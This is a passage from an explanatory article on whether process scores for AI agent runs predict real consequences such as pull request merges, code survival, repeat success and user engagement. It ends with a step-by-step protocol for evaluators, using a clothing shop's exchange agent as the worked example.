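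The evaluator needs the probabilities from both versions of a model, and most companies don't release the earlier version. The evaluator can instead score an agent's log with a different model. Progress advantage from Gemma4-4B predicted success on airline tasks for Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B with AUCs of 0.754 and 0.727. But the score works less well when it uses the wrong earlier version. In a controlled test on a box-pushing puzzle, scoring with the true earlier version picked a successful run every time, while scoring with a substitute did only 4.1 points better than choosing at random.

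These results support the first of the three claims. Progress advantage could be useful in live sessions where no outcome check exists, but Oh and colleagues include no baseline for length or cost in their main comparison, and they don't test whether progress advantage predicts anything beyond the benchmark's own result.

### Consequences outside the benchmark

#### Whether maintainers accept the code

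Coding agents submit many of their changes as pull requests, which a project's maintainers merge or reject. The people responsible for the code make this decision, but it depends heavily on the project, which limits its value as a measure of real success. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied 941 performance fixes by agents. Maintainers accepted 33% of the fixes submitted to repositories that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent requests, and 84% of those submitted to repositories that had merged over 90%.

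The reasons for rejection are also often unclear. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) analysed 11,048 closed pull requests, 717 of them by hand. Only 35.7% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Among merged requests, 15.4% needed feedback or direct changes from a reviewer. Even a perfect measure of the agent's work would therefore often fail to predict whether a request is merged.

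An evaluator can reduce the effect of differences between repositories by comparing pull requests within the same repository. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) adjusts for the repository statistically and estimates merge rates of 84.3% for Claude and 73.5% for Codex. The adjustment makes the comparison between agents fairer, but it doesn't show whether better steps led to more merges.

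High accuracy can also be misleading when most requests succeed. If maintainers merge 80% of requests, a rule that always predicts a merge has a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.89. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) reports that such a rule had a high F1 score on real data but an AUC of 0.500.

#### Whether the code lasts

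Merged code may still need repair. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracks agents' code after it is merged, compares it with human code in the same repository, and examines whether its survival can be predicted at merge time. Survival is an attractive outcome to test a score against because the agent and judge can't see it in advance, although code can also survive because nobody uses it.

Researchers don't yet agree on how long agents' code lasts. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes one study in which human lines outlasted those of every agent, and another in which code from some agents changed less often than human code. Results can depend on whether researchers include automatically generated files and how long they follow the code. Evaluators should make these choices before they see how the process scores perform.

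Most of the pull request studies lack the agent's log, so they can't test a process score. SWE-chat (Baumann et al.) links recorded sessions to the resulting code and identifies which lines the agent wrote. An evaluator could score the sessions now and check those lines six months later.

#### Whether the agent succeeds again

Whether an agent succeeds again on the same task is easier to measure. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, 268 of 876 combinations of model and task (30.6%) had both passes and failures over three runs. Two models had nearly equal success rates, 58.9% and 59.4%, but the first passed all three runs on 50.7% of tasks and the second on 42.5%. A single pass therefore leaves a lot of uncertainty about whether the agent would pass again, which a process score might reduce.

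Suppose an agent passes the jacket exchange twice, once carefully and once carelessly. Its next attempt starts afresh, so its chance of success depends on the agent and the task, not on which run the evaluator scored.

The evaluator should therefore score one passing run for each of many agent-task pairs, then test whether the score predicts the success rate in new runs. Easy tasks can produce both high scores and repeat success, so the evaluator should compare different agents on the same task. The new runs don't need to follow the same steps as the scored run. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of steps separately and suggest leaving it out of an overall reliability score when flexibility is useful.

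#### Whether people keep using it

Companies can test an agent on real users by giving two versions to randomly chosen groups. *ATLAS* (2026) describes how Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, used a diagnostic evaluation to improve its assistant. In a 14-day experiment with nearly two million users per group, paid orders rose by 6.13% and sessions abandoned within five seconds fell by 1.29%.

This is good evidence that the improved assistant worked better for the business. It supports the evaluation programme less directly, because developers using a simpler evaluation might have made the same improvements. And because the experiment compared two versions of the assistant, it doesn't show whether a score for a single run predicts what the user does next.

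*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) has a stronger design. The researchers fix the scoring method before any users see the new version, predict how engagement will change, and then compare the prediction with the experiment's result. After many experiments, they can calculate how often the predictions were right. However, engagement is a doubtful measure of success for some agents, because a customer who needs ten messages to exchange a jacket counts as more engaged than one who needs three.

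### A protocol for evaluators

The clothing shop could test its process score as follows.

1. **Choose the decision and the consequence.** Suppose the shop wants to know which completed exchanges an employee should review. A suitable consequence is whether the customer has to contact the shop about a mistake within 30 days. The shop should define "mistake" and fix the time limit before looking at any scores.

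2. **Collect enough runs and a full record.** The sample should include several agents, many kinds of request and, in tests, repeated runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the task, the attempt, the software versions, the budget, the length of the run, how it ended and the configuration of the scaffold. The number of bad outcomes matters as much as the number of runs. Yan and colleagues had 1,255 runs but only 208 successes on the hidden endpoint, and could miss gains below 0.024.

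3. **Fix the score and hide the consequence.** The shop chooses the judge, rubric and prompt, then scores every run before the 30 days are over. It also records whether the judge saw the outcome. Scoring a sample both with and without the outcome shows how much this knowledge affects the marks.

4. **Build a strong baseline.** The baseline starts with the outcome check and adds cost, length and simple counts such as repeated tool calls. The shop should also include the type of request, since exchanges of damaged goods may lead to more complaints however well the agent works.

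5. **Test the predictions on new tasks.** The shop fits the baseline on some kinds of request and tests it on others, first without the process score and then with it. Runs on the same task resemble one another, so the confidence interval should come from resampling whole tasks. Pairs of runs on the same task, with the same verdict and different consequences, provide a further check.

6. **Report the results that an average could hide.** These include the gain for each agent and the gain among passing runs alone. If the score helps only with the weakest agent, the shop has little reason to pay for it after replacing that agent.

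7. **Check whether the score improves the decision.** Suppose 50 of 1,000 completed exchanges contain a mistake and an employee has time to review 100. A random selection would find about 5 mistakes. If the baseline finds 14 and the baseline with the process score finds 18, the judge is worth the cost of finding 4 more.

The last step also depends on what errors cost. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a checker read the last few messages of each retail run and rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. Leaving aside its small running cost, the checker is worthwhile if catching a wrong result saves the shop more than about a fifth of what it loses by rejecting a correct one. But the checker ran only after the agent had finished, so a rejection wouldn't reverse a refund the agent had already paid.
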